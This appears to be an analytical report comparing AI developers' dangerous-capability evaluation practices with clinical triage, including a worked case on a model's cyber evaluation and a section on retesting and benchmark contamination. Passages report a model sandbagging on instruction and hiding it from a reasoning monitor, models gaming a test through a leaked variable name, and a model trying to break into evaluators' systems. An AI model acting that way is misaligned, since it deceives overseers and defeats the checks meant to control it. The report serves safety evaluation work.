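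In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new version. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it was still applying that version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

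*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a later OpenAI document from late September, suggests what a revision might contain. It argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework for this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model now passes through research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Before public release, the model undergoes more tests, including some by outsiders if it is among the most capable.

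OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised while staff were using the model. These alerts provide evidence that no test battery does, much like a caregiver's account of how a patient behaves at home.

### Anthropic drops the gate

Until February 2026, Anthropic also used a short assessment to decide whether a model needed a long one. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it was at least four times ahead on automated tests, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy asked for it.

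The current policy has no such numbers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still the latest on Anthropic's (2026) list of versions on 2 December.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model and some internal ones, and explains the threats, the test results, the safeguards and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report. For an internal model, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

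The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, usually hear about it afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks.

So the long assessment happens on a schedule regardless of the short tests' results, and a false negative can only delay it. If Anthropic released a model just after one report's coverage date and didn't judge it significantly more capable, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered it. Until then, the public would have only the system card, a document with test results published with the release.

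Small gains could also add up over several models without any one model triggering an early analysis. A system card can count as a public analysis, so each release may reset the baseline for the next one. A doctor who compared a patient's score only with last year's could miss a slow decline in the same way.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is mainly a long argument that draws on tests. Its section on misaligned AI, one of the threats it covers, takes up more than sixty pages and rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the limitations that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

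### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. Staff can add other evaluations if they need a clearer picture, and the company prepares a response plan for a model that reaches the alert threshold.

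Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, starts with tests of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. Microsoft considers these abilities "leading indicators" because a model would probably need them before it could do anything dangerous. Staff run the tests during the main phase of training, at the end of it, and before release. Models that perform at the frontier then get a deeper assessment of dangerous capabilities. Almost any leading model would reach this second stage, so the first stage mainly saves staff from running long assessments on weaker models that probably don't need them.

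G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, runs in-depth tests if its preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability. It also has a quick way to rule one out. G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is clearly below the threshold.

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it scores lower on a capability benchmark than another company's model that has already been assessed as safe. This is a bit like telling a patient that she doesn't have dementia because she did better on the Mini-Cog than a man whom specialists have already cleared. The comparison saves a lot of work when a model is far behind the frontier. But it assumes that the benchmark tracks the danger equally well in both models, and any mistake in the other company's assessment carries over.

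### The EU's Code of Practice

A developer can sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements. The Code asks for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market and "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at other points in the model's life. Each company chooses and justifies these points, which might depend on time, training compute or the number of users.

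Unlike OpenAI's scalable evaluations, the lighter tests can't replace the full assessment of a new model before release. They are run between full assessments, and a worrying result can bring the next one forward. The Code does allow a shortcut similar to G42's. A company can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, and equal or lower scores on light benchmarks are part of the proof.

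| | When the short battery runs | What sends a model on | Who decides | Long battery | Does a reassuring short result end the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before release, sometimes earlier | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | The group recommends and company leaders decide | Expert attacks, laboratory studies, outside evaluators | It can, if the group agrees |
| Anthropic | No fixed schedule or cut-off | The calendar, or a "significantly more capable" model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Tests, threat analysis and review of safeguards | Only until the next Risk Report |
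| Google DeepMind | In regular rounds | A score at the alert threshold | Internal governance bodies | Further evaluations where needed | Until the next round |
| Microsoft | During training, after it and before release | Frontier-level general ability | Senior executives | Tests of the dangerous capability itself | Until the next round |
| G42 | During development | Preliminary tests can't rule out the hazard | Internal governance board | In-depth tests with fine-tuning and tools | Yes, sometimes by comparison with another company's model |
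| EU Code | At points the company chooses | Release, or a sign that the last assessment is out of date | The company, which reports to the AI Office | Full risk assessment | No |

### Safety margins

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include a safety margin, which is the gap between the score that triggers an alert and the score that would indicate danger. Without this margin, a model could cross the danger level soon after one test and stay there until the next test.

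A simple calculation shows how large the gap should be. Let D be the score at which a model becomes dangerous, g the monthly rise in scores, T the months between tests, and S the months needed to prepare safeguards. Let E be the extra points that someone might later get from the same model with better tools or prompts. The alarm should go off at or below

D − g(T + S) − E

Suppose the danger level is 60, scores rise by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, safeguards take two months to put in place, and better tools could add 5 points. Scores could rise by 10 points over those five months, so the alarm should be set at 60 − 10 − 5, or 45. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the alarm has to drop to 35, or to 43 if the company tests every month. Google DeepMind's framework allows for both lowering the alarm and testing more often.

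A company willing to hold back a finished model can skip the short evaluation for dangers that arise only after release, but it still needs one for dangers that arise while staff are training or using the model.

The formula also assumes steady progress. If a new generation of models gains 20 points at once, the score could go from 44 at one test to 64 at the next, and the first alarm would come after the model was already dangerous. A larger margin would help, but it would also raise alarms about models that are still many months from danger.

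The biggest difficulty is that nobody really knows D. OpenAI describes its High threshold for biology in words, as meaningful help for a novice, and has no agreed way to turn that into a score on an automated test. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" without giving sizes. The only example is treating a model as over the threshold when OpenAI can't rule it out. This protects against uncertainty about the current model but doesn't ensure that the company gets timely warning about later models.

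### How outsiders rate the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risk, scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

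SaferAI wants each company to state how much risk it will accept, and then to set thresholds in pairs, so that if a measurable sign of danger reaches one level, a measurable safeguard must reach another. It also wants the thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. In risk analysis as a whole, which includes thresholds, even the imaginary best company scored only 39%, the lowest of the four categories. SaferAI suggests this may be partly because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

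The percentages are a rough guide at best. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. The scores are from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%.

SaferAI's complaint that vague commitments make decisions hard to predict is easier to confirm. It applies well to OpenAI's framework, because even someone who knew all of a model's short-battery scores couldn't predict whether the Safety Advisory Group would order a deep dive.

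The same criticism applies to how OpenAI handles elicitation. OpenAI says it tries to match what a capable attacker could get from a model, but its framework doesn't specify how much time or money testers should spend, or how they would know they had done enough. Two teams could follow it and reach very different scores. OpenAI admits the problem by calling every result a lower bound, but it doesn't say how far above that bound the true ability might be.

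Anthropic makes a serious case for leaving some of this open, arguing that the field is moving too fast to name the decisive tests in advance. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI finds the new Risk Reports valuable but points out that they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

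However, Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, recalls in *responsible scaling policy v3* that one goal of thresholds was to make developers hurry to prepare protections. A company that has said it isn't safe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections are ready has a strong reason to get them ready. It has less reason to hurry if it can decide later what counts as having the ability.

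California's law may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. SaferAI notes that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

Both sides have a point, but a company can be specific about its tests without committing to the same ones for years. It could publish its current cut-offs, with reasons, and explain each change. Medical bodies revise their cut-offs too.

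### Compared with clinical triage

The frameworks follow the order of clinical triage, with the quick test first, but they don't include the clinical practice of measuring how accurate that test is. The Alzheimer's Association sets a minimum sensitivity for triage blood tests. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity, but it sets no figure for either, so nobody can say how reassuring a low score is.

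Stopping after a low score can be reasonable for a minor update, but for a new frontier model, the arithmetic of two-stage testing is a reason to go straight to the long battery. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the same three options in both cases. Removing the option to stop early would be safer when the model is the most capable the company has built. The EU Code already does something similar by requiring a full assessment before release.

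The main drawbacks of an unnecessary safeguard are lost time, money and some usefulness, but the developer that bears these losses also interprets the tests. A developer can release its product sooner if the results are reassuring, whereas a family doctor has little to gain from a patient's clean result. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides a model needs deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. A model with reassuring short results might therefore never be independently tested. The outside tests that OpenAI described in November would close that gap for its most capable models if the evaluators have enough time and access to find something the company missed.

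## A worked case: the cyber evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks, and the company published enough about the decision for readers to follow it from first warning to release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and hardened systems are ones with extra defences.

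### From warning to release

OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company had concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof. It isolated its test environments, restricted network access, encrypted the model's weights and monitored all of Astra's tool use. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

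On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. The rating affected the terms of the release more than its date. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the widely available version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing working attacks. A small group of testers got fuller access.

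The delay that summer was also partly due to AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. Unlike a memory test, a realistic hacking test can hurt people outside the room, so a developer has to build a secure place to run it first.

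### The short tests

OpenAI had retired the automated tests it had relied on for the High threshold because they were saturated. These were CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other evaluators' tests were also becoming saturated. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises used by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

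One of the replacements, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for reaching milestones. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, puts Sol's score at 78.5%.

Astra could have earned its perfect score on ExploitBench while failing many of its attempts, because each model gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full credit. If attempts are independent and the flaws equally hard, a model that succeeds on 56% of its attempts has an even chance of scoring 100%, the same score as a model that never fails.

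OpenAI also suspects contamination. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to reach the goal. The system card warns that contamination may have "artificially inflated" the results. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% result among the model's achievements.

The company therefore built a refreshed version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. Astra's odds of success were about five times Sol's. With so few flaws, the size of the lead is uncertain. If each flaw counts as one independent trial, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 53 points, although testing both models on the same flaws narrows that range somewhat.

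Contamination may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%. Sol's score fell by even more, from 78.5% to 11.5%, and the newer flaws may be harder. OpenAI also describes the refreshed results as rates of complete success, so partial progress may have counted for less. Astra still outscored Sol on the refreshed set, so its advantage wasn't just due to better recall of old flaws.

| Short test | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
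|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | 20 recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to analyse without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 software components to break into | 4.5% | 45.5% |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards, but the 99.2% score left almost no room to measure further improvement. That score is again generous, since it counts the best of four attempts. The benchmark's programs were written privately to prevent contamination, but this did not prevent a ceiling effect.

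A faulty grader can also create a ceiling. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grading software couldn't always determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so even a perfect model would have lost marks. The company had another AI agent check the answers and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

### What the short tests alone would have supported

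OpenAI could have concluded from these scores that Astra was far better than Sol at turning flaws into attacks, but not that Astra was Critical. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a flaw that somebody has already found, and the Critical threshold is about finding new flaws in hardened systems. Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing this, because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. But its targets are single components, which OpenAI surrounds with further layers of defence in its own systems.

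The system card also gives no score on any of the cyber tests that would indicate Critical ability. Without one, a big improvement over Sol could justify little more than saying "we can't rule it out", as OpenAI did on 7 August. OpenAI hasn't said which tests it had run by then, and its conclusion already drew on expert opinion, so even the first warning wasn't based on the short battery alone.

While working on the 20 recent flaws in the refreshed set, Astra discovered and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. This was the set's most telling result because it was direct evidence of the ability that the threshold describes. The percentage would have looked the same without it, so somebody had to look at how the model had succeeded.

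### The expert-led tests

For the long battery, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software. They could watch for safety problems and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help and a good hint could have saved it days. To bring out its best performance, OpenAI gave Astra internet access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents.

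Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official public release, so they told Astra to try again on that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, it found several zero-days and went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

Software that only checked whether Astra had got in would have overstated the first browser result by recording it as a success, because the browser had been weakened. With 12 more hours of work, the experts got a result that applied to the real browser.

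A successful attack also leaves little room for a false positive, because it is clear whether the model got in. It is harder to know how far the two successes generalise. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" of these evaluations but describes only two, so Astra may have failed others. OpenAI also doesn't report how Sol did on the same targets. Two targets are a small sample of the "many" systems in the definition.

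The length of the tests also matters. Testers would have recorded a failure on the browser if they had stopped after 24 hours, or if they had used a short battery with a limit of an hour or two per task. A two-hour assessment in a clinic produces a score when the time is up, but an AI model's failure on a long test means very little unless the testers also report how long they let the model run.

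### What Irregular found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran three sets of challenges for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the biggest gain over Sol on FrontierCyber, where models attack real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. These results include the failures, unlike those from OpenAI's expert-led tests.

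| FrontierCyber difficulty, as predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulties don't fit the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that could solve 35% of challenges like these would still have about a 5% chance of failing all seven.

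Irregular's other two sets show the difference between short and long tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which contains long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On the short "Atomic" tasks, Astra scored 100% in two of the three categories, but Sol had already scored 94% and 85% in them. An evaluator who ran only the short tasks would have seen a modest improvement. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the small difference in the third category, evading detection, where Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%.

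Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. The two may define "hardened" differently. Irregular also didn't give Astra internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed, and may have given the model less time. Irregular's own browser challenge had one of the main protections switched off, so Astra's successful attack there wouldn't have compromised an ordinary browser.

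If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it would have had evidence of a large gain but little reason to say that Astra had crossed the threshold.

### The UK's practice network

The strongest outside support for the Critical rating came three months after the release. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test of the second route to that rating, a complete attack on a hardened target.

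The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range with a deliberately planted way in. The Zero Energy range has much stronger defences and no planted way in. Sol never compromised it, but GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did in all 12.

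The conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, although they had no login details. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. But the models had no internet access. The institute regards the result as a minimum and notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

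Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy in a single generation of models. It shows that Astra is well ahead of Sol but not by how much, since a score of zero and a perfect score both carry little information. Completion times were more useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 runs, and the institute might have concluded that only the newer model could reliably complete the test.

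The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The median successful run then cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an AI developer can afford to run a long test many times once somebody has built it. Clinics already have the neuropsychological tests, but they must pay for a specialist's time with each patient.

These results came too late to influence OpenAI's decision in September. The institute did examine how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning before the model's release, but OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time and couldn't complete the tests with longer tasks.

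### How much one case can show

Most of the evidence available in September came from OpenAI, which chose the tests, ran many of them and decided what to publish. Irregular's report matches the company's summary on the figures that appear in both, which is some reassurance, but it doesn't help with results that OpenAI left out. The company had a reason to avoid a false alarm, since a Critical rating meant extra work and delay, but a reputation for powerful models is also good for business.

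Astra is also only one model that tested positive, so its case can't show how often the short tests miss a dangerous model, just as one correctly diagnosed patient can't show the sensitivity of the MoCA. The improvement over Sol was unusually large, and the tests might have agreed much less on a model that was only slightly better than Sol.

### Biology stops at the short tests

OpenAI reached its conclusions about Astra's biological abilities differently. It uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting for the High threshold and four tests of biological design for Critical. The scores in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training can make a model look less able than it is.

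| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| AAV packaging prediction | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein prediction | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 screen | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
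| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds, so, as a precaution, OpenAI treats it as High and says that laboratory studies could still change that conclusion. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra appears to have answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. The refusals were all counted as correct, but leaving them out gives 86%, which is still above the threshold.

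OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of scores from twelve experts with PhDs, roughly the level of the third-best expert. Astra beat it comfortably. OpenAI thinks the test may be nearly saturated and is considering retiring it, although Astra's score of 48.4% doesn't look like a ceiling. Refusals could explain part of the gap between that score and 100%, and some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous.

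Less evidence supports the Critical thresholds. For three of the four tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls setting a threshold for these tasks "difficult" and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. A survey of what experts would find worrying can't show that a model scoring 0.74 on the coronavirus test is safe and one scoring 0.76 is dangerous. Astra was well short of most of these thresholds, so moderate changes to them wouldn't alter the verdict, but lowering the AAV threshold from 0.600 to 0.52 would. Sol scored 0.529 on the AAV test, almost exactly the same as Astra, so there was no sign of the jump that OpenAI saw in cyber.

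OpenAI gives these four scores as its reason for not treating Astra as Critical in biology. In cyber, experts spent days following up on worrying results from the short tests, but in biology OpenAI accepted low short-test scores as sufficient, even though a missed danger would be worst at the Critical level.

A model could also produce low scores on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was instructed to do this, so the result isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A model can't break into a hardened browser by underperforming, so the cyber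 verdict, unlike the biology verdict, doesn't depend on Astra having tried its best.

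## Testing again: practice, leaked questions and saturated tests

Much of the short-test evidence on GPT-6 Astra came from comparing it with the previous model. Doctors similarly compare a patient's score with her own earlier one, because someone who has always been sharp can decline a good deal and still pass. A patient who has always scored near the cut-off can also fail on a bad day without having changed.

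### How big a change has to be

The usual method is the reliable change index, which divides the difference between two scores by its standard error:

(X₂ − X₁) / SE, where SE = S × √2 × √(1 − r)

X₁ and X₂ are the two scores, S is the standard deviation of scores on the test, and r is its test-retest reliability. A common limit is 1.645 in either direction. Among people who haven't changed, chance alone would make 5% of scores fall by more than this limit and another 5% rise by more than it.

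People often do better the second time they take a test because they have practised. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* therefore uses a version of the index that subtracts the average gain in a control group before dividing.

*Adherence to the MIND diet and the odds of mild cognitive impairment* estimated how much MoCA scores change without treatment, using the placebo group of a three-year trial, whose members took the test every year. The widest 90% range was −2 to +4 points. Its midpoint is +1, so practice seems to have raised scores by about a point, and the standard error is about 1.8.

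| First MoCA score | Second score | At the usual cut-off | Change after subtracting practice | Divided by the standard error | Reliable decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 | Passes, then fails | −2 | −1.1 | No |
| 27 | 24 | Passes, then fails | −4 | −2.2 | Yes |
| 30 | 26 | Passes both times | −5 | −2.7 | Yes |

A doctor who looked only at the cut-off would worry about the first person and reassure the third, although the third has lost much more.

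Whether a change counts as reliable also depends on the limit used. The carotid stenting study counted anything beyond 1.0 as reliable, and by that standard about 16% of unchanged people would appear to decline. For the MMSE, *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* quotes data published by Tombaugh in 2005, which put the limit at about four points when the tests are less than 90 days apart. Near the top of the scale, losing a standard deviation of ability lowers the score by only two or three points, so a real decline could fail to count as reliable.

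### Practice and alternate forms

In *Practice effect and test–retest reliability of the Wechsler Memory Scale-Fourth Edition*, 56 people with dementia took a long memory battery twice, two weeks apart. Most scores barely rose, but on four measures, people with mild dementia improved by roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation. People need some memory to benefit from practice, so practice may hide decline most in its early stages, when doctors most want to detect it.

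One remedy is an alternate form, a second version of the test with different words or pictures of similar difficulty. People can't reuse answers they remember from the first version, but they can still get used to the task. Two forms are rarely equally hard, so a switch from one to the other can look like a change in the patient.

### A year of weekly tests

In *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment*, Hake, van der Velde and colleagues (2026) used alternate forms about as extensively as possible. Every week for up to a year, 24 people with MCI and 27 healthy people did an eight-minute memory exercise at home, with new material each time. They learned pairs, such as countries and their capitals or photographs of pasta shapes and their names, and were then tested, usually by choosing the correct match from four options.

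The software used each person's answers and response times to estimate how fast they were forgetting, and used that estimate to decide which pair to ask about next. People who forgot quickly saw fewer pairs, but saw each one more often. The final score is based on the speed of forgetting, and 100 is typical of a healthy young adult. The healthy participants averaged 83 and those with MCI 64.

Scores from different lessons had a mean correlation of 0.70, partly because of the gap between the groups. The correlation was 0.65 among healthy people and 0.56 among those with MCI. The random scatter in one person's weekly score was about 9 points, so the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 13. A fall would have to exceed about 22 points to be reliable, which is more than the average gap between the two groups. Comparing a ten-week average with an earlier ten-week average lowers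 this threshold to about 7 points, if the weekly errors are independent. A short test that people will take 39 times, as these participants did on average, can therefore show changes that two sittings would miss.

Hake and colleagues put the practice effect at only 0.2% per test, or 0.17 points a week for healthy people, but over a year of weekly tests that adds up to nearly nine points, which could hide a real decline. People with MCI gained only 0.07 points a week, and earlier research cited in the paper suggests that failing to improve with practice can itself be a warning sign. Since the material was new every week, participants can't have been remembering answers. They may have got better at using the software, or regular practice at recalling things may have helped them more generally.

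The lessons also differed in difficulty, with average scores ranging from 68 on the hardest to 88 on the easiest. The researchers could adjust for this because everyone took the same set of lessons, but a doctor who gave one patient two lessons could not.

The reported accuracy of up to 87% for MCI is an AUC based on the average of each person's sessions. A single session had an AUC of 82%, and the MoCA had 86% in the same people. With only 51 participants, the true AUC for the averaged sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 97%, so the study can't show which test is better.

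The two groups also differed in sex. Nineteen of the 24 people with MCI were men and 19 of the 27 healthy people were women, so guessing the diagnosis from sex alone would have been right 75% of the time. Men also scored lower on the test. The groups still differed by 12 points after adjusting for sex and age, so the test seems to detect impairment, but the 87% figure may be too high.

A sample this small can show that people will keep taking a weekly test and that their scores are fairly stable, but not that the test catches decline, because doctors diagnosed only one participant with Alzheimer's dementia during the study. The participants also came from a single research centre and averaged about 17 years of education. *Smartphone-based detection of subtle memory decline in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease* used a similar schedule, with three memory tasks every week or two for at least 30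 weeks.

### When the answers leak

An AI model doesn't improve by taking a test unless its developer trains it on the results. The closest thing to practice is contamination, where the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. Unlike a patient, who gets better at the task by practising, a model that has memorised the answers can score higher without gaining any ability.

Practice hides a patient's decline from the doctor, whereas contamination makes a model look improved when it isn't. That gives the evaluator a false alarm, which is usually safer than a missed change. But contamination can also hide a real gain. If the old and new models have both seen the answers, both will score near the top, and the test won't show a real difference between them.

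Evaluators usually check for contamination by writing fresh questions. On ExploitBench, for example, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on newly disclosed flaws, but those flaws may also have been harder. To separate contamination from difficulty, evaluators need a model that can't have seen the old questions. Suppose that model scores 50% on the old set and 45% on the fresh one, while a new model scores 80% and 60%. The fresh set is about 5 points harder, so contamination could account for roughly the other 15 points of the new model's 20-point drop.

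OpenAI's biology tests allow a cruder comparison. ProtocolQA covers well-known published laboratory procedures. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, and change several steps in any that came from a publication. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on ProtocolQA but beat the one on TroubleshootingBench. If published answers had helped it, it should have done relatively well on ProtocolQA. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the two thresholds may not be equally strict.

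OpenAI's newest biology tests use unpublished laboratory results. One concerns SHP2, a human protein that scientists have studied so much that a model might have learned the effects of some mutations in training. OpenAI gave the model the measurements for about half of the mutations, including the well-studied ones, and tested it on the rest.

A test can also contain clues to its answers. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model saw five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target. Only one did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model how many to look for. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true".

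If a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set of candidates, blind guessing among the 31 possible sets would succeed about 3% of the time. Knowing that only one candidate binds raises this to 20%. That clue could therefore take a model more than half of the way to the indicative threshold of 30% without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI discovered the problem by analysing transcripts of the model's work.

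OpenAI retired a DNA-design test scored by another AI model because, as models improved, it would have become harder to tell whether they were learning biology or copying the scorer's mistakes. Models can also attack the test itself. The AI Security Institute describes a cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

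### Replacing a test without losing the trend

When a test is saturated, evaluators need a harder one, but they can't simply put the new scores on the old trend line. They first have to run both tests on the same models. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Old test | New test | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.8 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 1.8 |
| C | 95% | 76% | 1.8 |

The gap in percentage points is 40 for the first two models but only 19 for the third, so adding a fixed number of points won't convert one score into the other. On the logit scale used in item response theory, the gap is the same for all three models. If the next model scores 90% on the new test, it would have scored about 98% on the old one. The evaluator can continue the old trend line and see a clear improvement that would have been only three points on the old test.

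This works only if the two tests rank models in the same order. OpenAI ran its retired biology tests and several current ones on both Astra and Sol:

| Test | Status | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | Retired | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Retired | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| AAV packaging | Kept | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein | New | 0.30 | 0.40 |
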